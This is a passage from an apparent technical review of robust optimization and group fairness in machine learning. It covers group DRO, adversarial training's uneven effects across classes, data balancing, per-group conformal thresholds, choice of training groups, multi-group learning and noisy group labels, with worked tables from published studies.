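| Chi-squared or Kullback–Leibler ball | Standard deviation (times a constant) | 0.73 | 0.76 |
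| Total variation ball, which limits how much probability moves | Half the gap between highest and lowest loss | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Cap on each example's weight | Average minus lowest loss | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Mix of the average and CVaR at α = 0.2 | CVaR minus average | 1.43 | 1.52 |

The change lowers the average loss from 0.57 to 0.48, which counts in its favour under every set. But it also widens the gap in loss between the bad records and the rest, so the standard deviation and the difference between CVaR and the average both rise, offsetting part of the gain. The total variation penalty depends only on the two extremes, so the minority's losses do not affect it.

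The weight cap is CVaR with α just below 1. At this setting, the adversary raises almost every example's weight by the same small factor and takes that weight from the examples with the lowest losses. Although the method is supposed to help the worst-off, CVaR is then nearly an average over everyone except the best-served few. It becomes an objective for the worst-off only when α is small.

Gotoh and colleagues show how large these differences can be by simulating a retailer who must order stock. Most of the demand figures come from a population with a mean of 10, and about a tenth come from one with a mean of 100. The retailer orders 24 units when ignoring uncertainty, 44 with a chi-squared set, and 18 with a weight cap. The smallest order makes very high costs more extreme, so by the standard of the chi-squared set, it is less robust than the order that ignores uncertainty. Their approximation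 holds only for small sets, but it gives a designer a reason to check where the losses are spread out before choosing the set's shape.

### One radius, unequal costs

Adversarial training doesn't require a list of groups either. It applies the same limit ε to every example, but the resulting protection can still be very unequal. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes, and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255. The table shows error rates in per cent under ordinary and adversarial training.

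| Class | Error on unaltered images | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 → 34.8 | 100 → 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 → 26.9 | 100 → 66.4 |
| Car | 1.8 → 6.1 | 100 → 34.3 |
| Ship | 3.5 → 6.4 | 100 → 40.8 |

For cats, the model lost 23.5 points of ordinary accuracy and gained 17.3 points of accuracy under attack. For cars it lost 4.3 points and gained 65.7. Xu and colleagues saw similar patterns with another dataset, another network and other kinds of robust training.

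They explain the pattern with two classes of equal size whose examples form round clouds, one compact and the other more spread out. The spread-out class is harder because more of its examples fall on the wrong side of the boundary. Guarding against changes of size ε is equivalent to training on the same clouds after moving each one ε closer to the other. This shifts the boundary with the fewest total errors towards the harder class, so ordinary errors rise for that class and fall for the easier one.

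A larger radius widens the gap. Ma, Wang and Liu, in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* (2022), trained networks with limits from 4 to 16 steps and attacked them all with changes of 16 steps, the highest limit used in training. In one network, average accuracy under attack rose from 28.9 to 41.3 per cent as the training limit increased. Accuracy on ships rose from 34.2 to 62.4 per cent, but accuracy on cats fell from 12.0 to 7.8 per cent.

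More recent evidence suggests that this pattern extends beyond a few training methods. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) calculates the average change that each class can provably withstand in 17 robust CIFAR-10 models. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the models, and cars were the strongest in 10. Models that were more robust overall tended to have larger gaps between classes. Because the same classes are repeatedly the weakest, Shah and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in the images rather than the training.

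Xu and colleagues worry that a face-identification system could give different ethnic communities different levels of security, but results for groups of people are more mixed than for classes such as cats and cars. In *Fast & Fair* (2024), robust training sometimes narrowed the gaps between groups, but with a very small radius the gaps could grow. On one dataset, a radius of 0.18 reduced all the measured gaps in the training data, but test accuracy fell from about 78 to 73 per cent. Longer training at a radius of 0.2 removed any gap in positive predictions, but only because the model stopped making them for anyone.

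Most of the proposed remedies give up the single radius or the equal weights. Xu and colleagues limit how far any class's error may exceed the average. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) adds DRO over the classes to adversarial training, which gives more weight to the classes with the highest losses. *DAFA* (2024) focuses on the boundaries between a hard class and the classes most similar to it, because moving these boundaries helps the hard class more than moving its boundaries with dissimilar classes. It gives each class its own weight and its own limit on changes, according to the overview in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025). All three methods need to know which class each example belongs to. That is easy when the class is the label the model has to predict, but a speech company that wanted to do the same for accents would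 first have to find out each speaker's accent.

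## What does worst-group training do to the groups it names?

A designer who has a group label for every training example can use group DRO, which minimises the highest loss among the listed groups. On CelebA, this more than doubled accuracy for blond men but increased the total number of errors. On hospital records, it rarely helped any group. More recent work suggests that a designer can often get much of the benefit by balancing the data or adjusting a trained model.

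### How the weights move

Since the worst mixture for any given model is just its highest-loss group, a training algorithm could find that group at every step and train on nothing else. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings, so theirs shifts weight gradually. It keeps a weight q_g for each group g and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with the same chance for each, and pick a training example from it.
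2. Compute the model's loss ℓ on that example and multiply the group's weight q_g by exp(η × ℓ), where η is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they again sum to one.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to q_g.

The speech recogniser has a loss of 0.10 on accent A and 0.60 on accent B. If the two weights start equal, η is 0.1 and the model stays fixed, B's weight reaches 62 per cent after ten examples from each accent and 92 per cent after fifty.

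In real training, the model also changes. As it improves on group B, the gap between the two losses shrinks, and the weights settle once the losses are equal. The final weights can therefore be split between the groups, even though the worst case for a fixed model is normally a single group. These weights act as the exchange rate between the groups' losses in Słowik and Bottou's theorem. If the losses never become equal, nearly all the weight ends up on one group.

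For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm's expected error is at most roughly proportional to m/√T, where m is the number of groups and T the number of steps. Doubling the number of groups therefore requires about four times as many steps for the same guarantee. The proof does not cover neural networks, but the algorithm worked well on them and took about as long to run as ordinary training.

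### Why the first attempt failed

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned standard networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The smallest group in MultiNLI has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. Each example in this group is a pair of sentences in which the second follows from the first but contains a misleading word such as "never".

At first they trained the networks to fit almost every training example. The loss was then close to zero in every group, so group DRO had no high-loss group to give more weight to. On new photographs from CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.1 per cent, the same as with average-loss training. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by less than one point on MultiNLI, but from 60.0 to 76.9 per cent on Waterbirds.

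They then kept the networks from memorising the training data by stopping training early or by adding a strong penalty on large parameter values. When a network cannot fit every example, the training objective determines which examples it gets wrong. With early stopping on Waterbirds, average-loss training fitted 7.1 per cent of the training photographs in its worst group, while group DRO fitted 74.2 per cent. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new examples, in per cent.

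| Dataset | Average-loss, fully trained | Average-loss, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Early-stopped group DRO beats fully trained average-loss models by 26 points on Waterbirds and 47 on CelebA. The gaps grow to 79 and 63 points if both methods stop early, but that comparison overstates the benefit because early stopping makes average-loss training much worse for the rare groups. When Sagawa and colleagues searched more widely for each method's best settings, group DRO led average-loss training by 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI, so the benefit is large even against a strong baseline.

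Small groups also tend to lose more accuracy between training and new data. In the Waterbirds model with a strong penalty, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues add a term to each group's loss before comparing groups:

adjusted loss = training loss + C/√n_g

Here n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the designer tunes. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, the amount added is about 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. The smallest group therefore keeps gaining weight relative to the largest until its training loss is about 0.23 lower than the largest group's.

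The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent. With C = 4, smaller groups did better and larger ones did worse, so C moves errors from one group to another as well as serving as what appears to be a correction for overfitting.

### Errors avoided and added per thousand people

Because blond men are so rare in CelebA, even a large gain for them can come with many more errors for other people. Average accuracy is 94.8 per cent for the fully trained average-loss model but 91.8 per cent for the group DRO model that stopped early. We can convert this difference into numbers of people by assuming that blond men make up 0.85 per cent of the people photographed, as they do in the training data, and that they are the worst-served group under both models.

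| Errors per 1,000 people | Average-loss training | Group DRO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men (8.5 people) | 5 | 1 | −4 |
| Everyone else (991.5 people) | 47 | 81 | +34 |
| Total | 52 | 82 | +30 |

Group DRO adds between eight and nine errors for each error it avoids. If another group had the lowest accuracy under group DRO, blond men did better than the table shows. But even perfect accuracy for them would avoid only five errors.

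Each blond man's risk of error falls from 59 to 12 per cent, while the average risk for everyone else rises from 4.7 to 8.2 per cent. Individually, blond men gain far more than others lose, but their error rate is still higher than the average for everyone else.

Better tuning reduces the loss in average accuracy. With the best settings from the wider search, average accuracy falls only from 94.9 to 92.9 per cent, while worst-group accuracy rises from 47.8 to 88.9 per cent. Under the same assumptions, group DRO then avoids 3.5 errors per thousand people and adds 23.5, or about seven for each one avoided.

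The extra errors may well fall on dark-haired people, though these averages do not show who bears them. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, took trained models and multiplied the score for each hair colour by its own constant. If a model scores a photograph 0.7 for dark hair and 0.3 for blond, tripling the blond score changes the answer to blond. Raising the blond score corrects some errors on blond men but also makes the model call some dark-haired people blond.

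Scaling chosen to help the worst group raised that group's accuracy from 34.5 to 82.8 per cent for an average-loss model on CelebA. Much of group DRO's gain may therefore come from predicting "blond" more often. This probably does not explain the whole gain, because group DRO still offered better trade-offs between average and worst-group accuracy when Seo and Han applied the same scaling to both kinds of model.

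### Hospital records

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested group DRO on five prediction tasks from three databases of patient records. Three of the tasks were to predict death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days for 212,140 patients in a Stanford database. The other two were to predict death in hospital for 21,139 and 30,680 patients in two intensive-care databases. They grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity, one attribute at a time.

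Their baseline was average-loss training on all patients together. They compared it with training a separate model for each group, giving each group an equal share of every training batch, and choosing the final model by its worst-group performance. They also tried five versions of group DRO:

- one that compared groups on raw loss
- one with an adjustment that grew with group size
- one with an adjustment that shrank with group size
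- one that subtracted the part of the loss due to how common the outcome was in the group
- one that set the weights using AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to one who did not

These approaches rarely beat the baseline overall, for the worst group or for any single group. Most of the exceptions were in calibration, or how closely predicted risks match actual rates. For example, when predicting deaths in the Stanford data, equal batches improved calibration for Black patients, and group DRO improved it slightly for patients aged 75 to 90.

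When age defined the groups, group DRO made predictions of death worse, especially for younger patients. Their losses rose, and ranking and calibration got worse. Differences in death rates probably explain part of this. About 4.1 per cent of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.6 per cent of those aged 30 to 45. A model that predicted the group's death rate for every patient would have a loss of about 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger. Group DRO on raw loss would therefore give more weight to older patients even if the model was already predicting their deaths as well as it could.

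The version of group DRO that subtracts this part of the loss did the least damage, which fits the explanation. But death rates cannot be the only cause, because the AUC version did the most damage and does not compare groups on loss.

The contrast with CelebA may come partly from how researchers defined the groups. Sagawa and colleagues combined the label with a misleading feature, so a shortcut that works for most people fails for the smallest group. Grouping patients by age or sex alone does not isolate the cases where a shortcut fails. The Stanford models also had age, sex and race among their inputs, and Liang and colleagues' theorem implies that a model need not trade one group's accuracy for another's when the inputs reveal each person's group. Noisy records or too few patients are then more likely to limit a group's accuracy, and reweighting does not fix either problem.

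Pfohl and colleagues similarly conclude that a hospital that wants better predictions for a group may need to collect more data on it or find new measurements that make the outcome easier to predict. They caution that their large datasets and flexible models may hide benefits that would appear with small or very unbalanced data. Black patients, the smallest racial group they listed in the Stanford data, still numbered 8,189, or 3.9 per cent. Some of their estimates for small groups were also imprecise.

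Results for heart scans are somewhat better. In *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025), models outlined the heart in magnetic resonance images. Group DRO improved the outlines for Black subjects, but the gain was not statistically significant and accuracy stayed significantly lower than for White subjects. Combining group DRO with oversampling, which shows the model scans from the rarer group more often, helped Black subjects the most and reduced accuracy the least for White subjects.

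### Does balancing the data work as well?

A designer can give every group an equal share of the data and minimise the average loss, instead of searching for the worst group during training. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) treats both approaches as kinds of reweighting. Group DRO changes how much each example's loss counts, while resampling changes how often each group appears in a training batch. A designer can also discard examples until every group is the size of the smallest, which on CelebA would leave 5,548 of the 162,770 photographs.

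Seo and Han compared these methods on CelebA using the same network. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 34.5 | 95.5 |
| Group DRO | 88.4 | 93.2 |
| Reweighting by group | 88.6 | 92.9 |
| Discarding down to equal groups | 87.8 | 91.9 |

The last three methods differ in worst-group accuracy by less than the variation between runs. Discarding about 97 per cent of the photographs lowered average accuracy by little more than a percentage point compared with group DRO. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which accompanies a software library for testing robustness, reviews earlier comparisons and also describes resampling and reweighting as competitive on the common benchmarks.

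But balancing sometimes fails. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than even average-loss training, and Sagawa and colleagues suspect that it overemphasised the rare group to the detriment of the others. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* also cites evidence that in networks large enough to memorise their training data, removing majority examples can work where adding weight to the minority does not.

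Mixes with unequal shares of each group can also work well. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the accuracy of a simplified classifier for 117,649 mixes of four groups. Averaged over the groups, accuracy was 92.1 per cent for the balanced mix and at least 91.8 per cent for a tenth of all the mixes. When they trained networks on 343 mixes of each of four image and text datasets, many unbalanced mixes again did about as well as the balanced one.

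Resampling the existing data could help when examples from a rare group are expensive to collect. In one variant of Waterbirds, oversampling until the groups had equal shares left worst-group accuracy at 37 per cent, about one point lower than without oversampling. Oversampling towards a mix that Pan and colleagues derived from their theory raised it to 54 per cent, and discarding examples to reach a mix of this kind raised it to 85 per cent.

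Average-loss training is a stronger baseline when researchers tune it well. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared about a dozen methods, including group DRO and resampling, on seven image datasets. Many did not reliably beat average-loss training. Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, did better, and one form consistently narrowed the gaps between groups without lowering accuracy.

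The baseline in this comparison took groups into account, though. Tan and colleagues trained many average-loss models and kept the one whose accuracy on each group came closest to the best that any of the models achieved for that group. A designer who copied this approach would still need to decide which groups to measure.

Tan and colleagues also ask whether a method makes any group worse off than the baseline does. The CelebA model in the table of errors would fail that test, because the 34 extra errors per thousand people must come from at least one of the other three groups.

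Tuning for a rare group requires enough examples of it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, chose settings using validation data as skewed as their training data, and found that it held too few minority examples for reliable choices. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem on Waterbirds by balancing the backgrounds in their validation data. A random sample of the same size would have held about 14 waterbirds on land, so one photograph would have moved that group's accuracy by seven points. Real projects may therefore find it harder to get the gains that researchers report on this dataset.

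Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) report in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* that when only the proportions of groups change, the standard methods now perform about equally well and further tuning brings no improvement. In a harder case they tested, blond men never wore glasses in the training data and always wore them in the test data. Worst-group accuracy was 25.0 per cent with average-loss training, 59.2 per cent with group DRO, and 82.8 per cent with their own method, which also prepares for changes within each group. Naming a group thus still protected it considerably when its members looked different in the test data than in training, but much less than when they looked the same.

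### Changing the threshold instead of the model

Some systems can indicate uncertainty by returning more than one label. Conformal prediction builds sets of labels that contain the right one at a chosen rate, for example 90 per cent. The designer sets aside some labelled examples and gives each a score, which is high when the model assigned a low probability to the true label. The designer then chooses the threshold that 90 per cent of these scores do not exceed. For a new photograph, the set contains every label with a score at or below the threshold.

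In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) tested this on Waterbirds and CelebA with four pretrained image networks. They trained each network's last layer in five ways, including average-loss training, group DRO and balanced subsampling.

In one Waterbirds setting, the average-loss model's sets contained the right label for 89 per cent of all photographs but only 51 per cent of those showing waterbirds on land. This is compatible with the 90 per cent guarantee, which applies to photographs as a whole and not to each group. Waterbirds on land made up 2.5 per cent of the photographs used to set the threshold, so covering about 91 per cent of the rest was enough to reach the target.

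Octadion and colleagues then gave each group its own threshold, based only on that group's scores. This raised coverage for the worst group to 85 per cent without changing the model. A new photograph's group depends on its label, which the system doesn't yet know, so the method compares each possible label's score with the threshold for the group that label would imply. For a bird on land, it compares the score for "waterbird" with the threshold for waterbirds on land, and the score for "landbird" with the threshold for landbirds on land.

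Across the eight combinations of network and dataset, the choice of training method changed worst-group coverage by up to 36 percentage points when all groups shared a threshold, but by at most 2.4 points when each group had its own.

Retraining an entire network on Waterbirds showed the same pattern. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 52 to 74 per cent, while reweighting by group lowered it to 47 per cent. With group thresholds, however, worst-group coverage differed by only 0.4 points across average-loss training, group DRO and reweighting.

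A threshold that 90 per cent of a group's scores fall below will cover roughly 90 per cent of that group under any model, and Octadion and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage is close to its target by construction. The more informative finding is how badly a shared threshold can fail, and how much of the gap training can close. With a shared threshold, average-loss training covered 51 per cent of the worst group in one setting, and retraining the last layer on group-balanced data raised this to 85 per cent.

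Higher coverage often comes from larger sets. These tasks have only two labels, so a set that contains both gives the user no information about which is right. In the same Waterbirds setting, group thresholds increased the average set size for waterbirds on land from 1.08 to 1.28 labels, so at least 28 per cent of the sets contained both. The best robust training method reduced the average to 1.16. Robust training gave the worst group smaller sets in most of the other settings too, although the evidence was too weak to rank the methods.

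Equal coverage may also fail to produce equal outcomes. Octadion and colleagues cite a study by Cresswell and colleagues in which people used prediction sets to make decisions. Equalising coverage led to the largest gap in outcomes of any rule in the study, because it widened the difference in set sizes between groups.

Whether to intervene in training therefore depends on how people will use the output. If a person reviews uncertain cases, group thresholds are an easy way to flag errors that a shared threshold would miss, and better training can then reduce how many cases need review. If the system has to give a single answer, a wider set does not help a blond man whom the system labels wrongly, so the designer has to change the data, the training or the way the system turns scores into answers.

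Group thresholds also require the system to know or guess a person's group at each prediction. Guessing gave coverage within two points of the result for the true groups in 30 of 34 cases. But it can mean inferring a sensitive attribute that someone has not disclosed, and Octadion and colleagues advise against using such guesses in decisions about individuals. Group DRO needs group labels only during training. That could matter to a lender, since a law that forbids separate models for different groups may well forbid separate thresholds too.

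## How does the way groups are drawn change who benefits?

When a model does worse for one group than for another, designers often use those same groups in training, either by giving them equal shares of the data or by using them as the groups in group DRO. This can fail when the groups do not capture the cause of the gap.

Models that look for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays perform differently for men and women, and training on equal numbers of each did not remove the gap. Other researchers tested whether breast shadows caused it and concluded that they did not. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, then clustered the images by how the model represented them internally and examined the clusters with the worst predictions. They found that the model was relying on chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. In one dataset, among patients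 without a collapsed lung, 23.0 per cent of men and 14.7 per cent of women had a drain, so a model that treats a drain as a sign of the condition will tend to raise more false alarms for men. When Olesen and colleagues equalised the rate of drains in the test data, the gap between the sexes was no longer statistically significant. They did not rule out that differences in the patients' other illnesses also contributed.

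### Training on the groups with the visible gap

Alloula, Jones and colleagues built an experiment around this pattern in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*. Each example has a label to predict and two other attributes, A and S, which in the X-ray case would be the drain and the patient's sex. A is a shortcut that matches the label in 87.5 per cent of the training examples but only half of the test examples. In training, it matches for 95 per cent of one S group and 80 per cent of the other, so a model that relies on it can perform differently on the two S groups.

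They imposed these proportions on four datasets.

| Dataset | Label | A (shortcut) | S (visible gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Odd or even | Background colour | Digit colour |
| Chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Perceived gender | Smiling |
| Online comments | Toxic or not | Mention of gender | Mention of religion |

The experiments compared four methods on each dataset: group DRO, equal sampling of the groups, a network with a separate output layer for each group, and a network trained to represent all groups alike. The groups were drawn in up to 15 ways. Training on the S groups gave worse overall results than average-loss training in 10 of the 16 combinations of method and dataset.

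The next table shows accuracy for the S groups, averaged over group DRO and equal sampling.

| Groups used in training | Lowest accuracy across S groups | Gap between S groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (average-loss training) | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| S | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| S and label | 0.699 | 0.074 |
| Random groups | 0.693 | 0.075 |
| A and label | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| A, S and label | 0.792 | 0.020 |

The drop from 0.705 to 0.694 is smaller than the variation between runs, and random groups did about as badly. On these figures, training on the S groups mainly failed to help. Training on A and the label raised the lowest accuracy by much more than the variation between runs, although this grouping ignores S. The evidence on the gap is narrower because most of the average gap came from the digits, where it was 0.194 before any intervention. On CelebA and the comments, it was already below 0.01 in the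 test data.

### What reweighting can undo

The reason is easiest to see with 4,000 training examples in the same proportions.

| | A matches the label | A conflicts with the label |
|---|---|---|
| First S group | 1,900 | 100 |
| Second S group | 1,600 | 400 |

Group DRO can change how much weight each S group gets, but not the mix of examples within a group. Even if it puts all the weight on the second group, the shortcut, A, still matches the label in four out of five examples, so the model can still lower its training loss by using it. Grouping by both A and the label separates the 3,500 examples where they match from the 500 where they conflict. With equal weight on each of these groups, A matches the label only half the time and no longer helps with prediction.

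Alloula and colleagues measure how closely the training data can be made to match the test data by reweighting different sets of groups. The label and the attributes A and S define eight combinations, each of which makes up an eighth of the test data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training and test shares starts at 0.527. The best reweighting of the S groups leaves it unchanged, while reweighting by A and the label reduces it to 0.113. The remaining divergence comes from an imbalance in S, as the second S group supplies 80 per cent of the conflicting examples but only 46 per cent of the matching ones. Reweighting by all three removes this imbalance and brings the divergence to zero.

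Groupings that could get closer to the test data generally produced better models, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97 in absolute value. Randomly splitting the useful groups into smaller ones made little difference, which fits this pattern because it leaves the divergence from the test data unchanged.

This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it does not show how often real gaps arise this way. Alloula and colleagues knew the shortcut and the make-up of the test data in advance, and a hospital would usually know neither. They also studied only shortcuts, but a model may do badly on a group because the group has few examples or because doctors record its diagnoses less accurately.

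*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) finds across a range of datasets and models that adding or upweighting a group's data is crucial in some cases and makes no difference in others. How well the model's internal representation separates the groups helps predict which case applies. The paper also warns that people could misuse this finding to avoid investing in data on marginalised groups.

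### Groups for judging and groups for training

The group DRO objective uses one list of groups both to define success and to decide what the adversary may reweight. In Alloula and colleagues' experiment, these two purposes called for different lists. The researchers judged the models partly by accuracy on the S groups, but raising that accuracy required training on groups that took account of A.

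The groups used for evaluation and the groups used for training also need different justifications. If a hospital owes men and women equally good diagnoses, it should compare its results by sex, whatever causes any gap. Whether to define the training groups by sex, chest drains or something else depends on why the model fails, which the hospital can investigate. A moral reason to protect a group therefore doesn't by itself justify including that group in the uncertainty set.

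A designer therefore needs data on possible causes of error, such as medical devices or types of scanner, as well as on the people the model serves. Alloula and colleagues recommend investigating the errors before choosing a method, and they advise against intervening in training at all if nobody knows whether the recorded attributes relate to the problem. That advice applies to the list of groups used in training, and the hospital would still have reason to report its results by sex.

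### People the list leaves out

Training on an incomplete list of groups can make an unlisted group worse off. Suppose the speech example also includes a few speakers of a third accent, C, which the company has not listed. Model 1 gets 20 per cent of their words wrong, and Model 2 gets 70 per cent wrong. Group DRO on accents A and B still yields Model 2, so the worst-served group, C, has a loss of 0.70. Group DRO on all three accents would yield Model 1, whose highest loss is 0.60. Average-loss training would also yield Model 1.

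Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. In any population of two or more groups, there is at least one group for which, if it is omitted, either average-loss training is already optimal for the remaining groups, or group DRO can return a model that serves the omitted group worse than average-loss training does. With two groups, this is because average-loss training already minimizes the weighted sum of their losses, so a method that lowers the listed group's loss further must raise the other's. The theorem does not show that every omission does harm.

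A designer may not be able to list in advance every group that will matter. Gourabathina and colleagues point out that new variants, vaccination and changes in treatment altered which groups of patients mattered clinically during the COVID-19 pandemic, so a model trained to protect the groups known early on could fail those that emerged later.

Other people are on the list only as part of a broad category. Alloula and colleagues cite a finding by Movva and colleagues that the performance of clinical risk scores often varied more within four common ethnic categories than between them. But finer categories need more data. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) evaluates a COVID-19 risk model. Its patients gave 8 different answers about their race and 48 about their ethnicity, but there were too few patients to analyse even race and Hispanic ethnicity in combination.

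Checking each attribute separately can also miss people who belong to two groups at once. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that approves only Black men and white women. Suppose 400 people apply for a loan, 100 in each combination of race and gender, and all would repay it. The model would wrongly reject half the applicants of each race and each gender, so separate checks would find no disparity, even though it rejects every Black woman and every white man.

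| Approved | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White applicants | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a model refuses every Black woman and every white man, but checks by race and by gender each find no gap. If the groups are men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, the error rate is 50 per cent for each group. The group DRO objective, measured in errors, would then be the same as for a model that approves applicants by coin toss.

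Crossing the attributes solves this example, but ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated group among so many is computationally hard in the worst case. Standard learning methods can still search for it in practice. On a dataset about communities and crime, the researchers approximately equalised false positive rates across every group definable by a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes.

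No method can protect every possible group, because the people a model gets wrong are themselves a group with an error rate of 100 per cent. Somebody therefore has to decide which groups count.

### Guarantees for many overlapping groups

Multi-group learning produces a single predictor for a long list of groups that may overlap. Rothblum and Yona formalised it in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability* (2021). The aim is to limit every group's regret, while group DRO minimises the highest loss. In the version that Tosh and Hsu use in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021), the predictor f must satisfy

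L(f | g) ≤ min over h of L(h | g) + ε_g, for every group g

where L(f | g) is the mean loss of f on group g, h ranges over a class of models, and ε_g is an allowance that shrinks as the number of examples from the group grows.

Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, reviews the algorithms for doing this. One of Tosh and Hsu's, called PREPEND, builds a list of rules:

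1. Start with one model for everyone.
2. Search for a group and a model that does clearly better on that group than the current predictor.
3. Add a rule to the front of the list that assigns this model to that group.
4. Repeat until the search finds nothing.

Each new rule lowers the average loss, so the process ends. In the speech example, the list would use Model 2 for accent B and Model 1 for everyone else. The losses would be 0.10 and 0.30, and neither model achieves both alone.

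This works because the recogniser can detect a speaker's accent from the audio. As in Liang and colleagues' lending example, there is no longer a trade-off between the groups once the inputs reveal who belongs to them. Overlapping groups can still require incompatible predictions under some measures of loss. In Rothblum and Yona's example, the loss combines accuracy with a requirement on how the model treats similar individuals, and two groups need opposite predictions for the people who belong to both.

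The price is mainly data on small groups. With finite lists of groups and models, the allowance is roughly proportional to

√(log(number of groups × number of models) / n_g)

as *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (2024) reports, where n_g is the number of examples from the group. With a million candidate models, going from a thousand groups to a million raises the allowance by only about 15 per cent. A group with 100 examples, however, has an allowance ten times as large as a group with 10,000. A designer can therefore add many groups to the list cheaply, but adding a small group does not give it much protection.

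Okoroafor extends the analysis to infinite collections of groups and finds how many examples any method needs, up to logarithmic factors. The number grows with 1/ε², where ε is the limit on each group's regret multiplied by its share of the population. If ε is 0.001, a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population can have a regret of up to 0.1. To guarantee the same regret limit for every group that makes up at least a share γ of the population, Okoroafor's general algorithm needs a number of examples that grows with 1/γ², a factor of 10,000 when γ is 1 per cent. If each person belongs to a limited number of groups that the system can list, another algorithm reduces this factor to 1/γ, or 100.

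Calibration across many groups can require still more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, for a permitted error of ε, the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε³ when the number of groups may grow as a power of 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for calibration over the whole population. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about eight times as much data instead of four.

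### Wrong and uncertain group labels

In practice, group labels can be wrong. People may conceal their religion or sexual orientation for fear of discrimination, and companies may guess income from postcodes. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) calculate how much such errors can weaken a fairness guarantee. Suppose a model meets a fairness criterion, such as a minimum rate of correct approvals, for the recorded groups. If the errors do not change a group's size, the model can miss the criterion for the true group by at most the share of its members whose label is wrong. If 10 per cent of the group's members are mislabelled, the model can miss by at most 10 percentage points.

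Wang and colleagues tested this on US census records by predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. With correct labels for three racial groups, meeting the criterion raised the error rate only from 14.47 to 14.59 per cent. They then changed between 10 and 50 per cent of the group labels at random. Models trained on these labels still met the criterion for the recorded groups, but missed it by more for the true groups as the share of wrong labels grew.

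They tried two remedies. One surrounds each recorded group with an uncertainty set large enough to contain the true group, and requires the model to meet the criterion throughout that set. The other uses a small extra dataset with both true and recorded labels to estimate how likely each person is to belong to each group. On average, models trained with either remedy met the criterion for the true groups at every level of noise, but they made more errors overall, especially with the first. A model that predicts a low income for everybody would also meet this criterion, so the extra errors matter when judging these results.

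Alloula and colleagues found that group DRO still worked fairly well with some wrong group labels when the groups captured the shortcut. Performance fell once more than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, but even with half of them wrong, the lowest accuracy across the S groups was 0.741, compared with 0.705 for average-loss training. However, they too chose the errors at random. Errors would probably do more damage if they were concentrated among the people for whom the model already performs badly, which might happen if those people have the most reason to hide their group.

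Sometimes a single label is the wrong description. A Waterbirds photograph may show both land and water, for example. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, let each example belong partly to several groups. If p_ig is the estimated probability that example i belongs to group g, the loss of the group, apart from a correction for its size, is

Σᵢ p_ig ℓᵢ / Σᵢ p_ig

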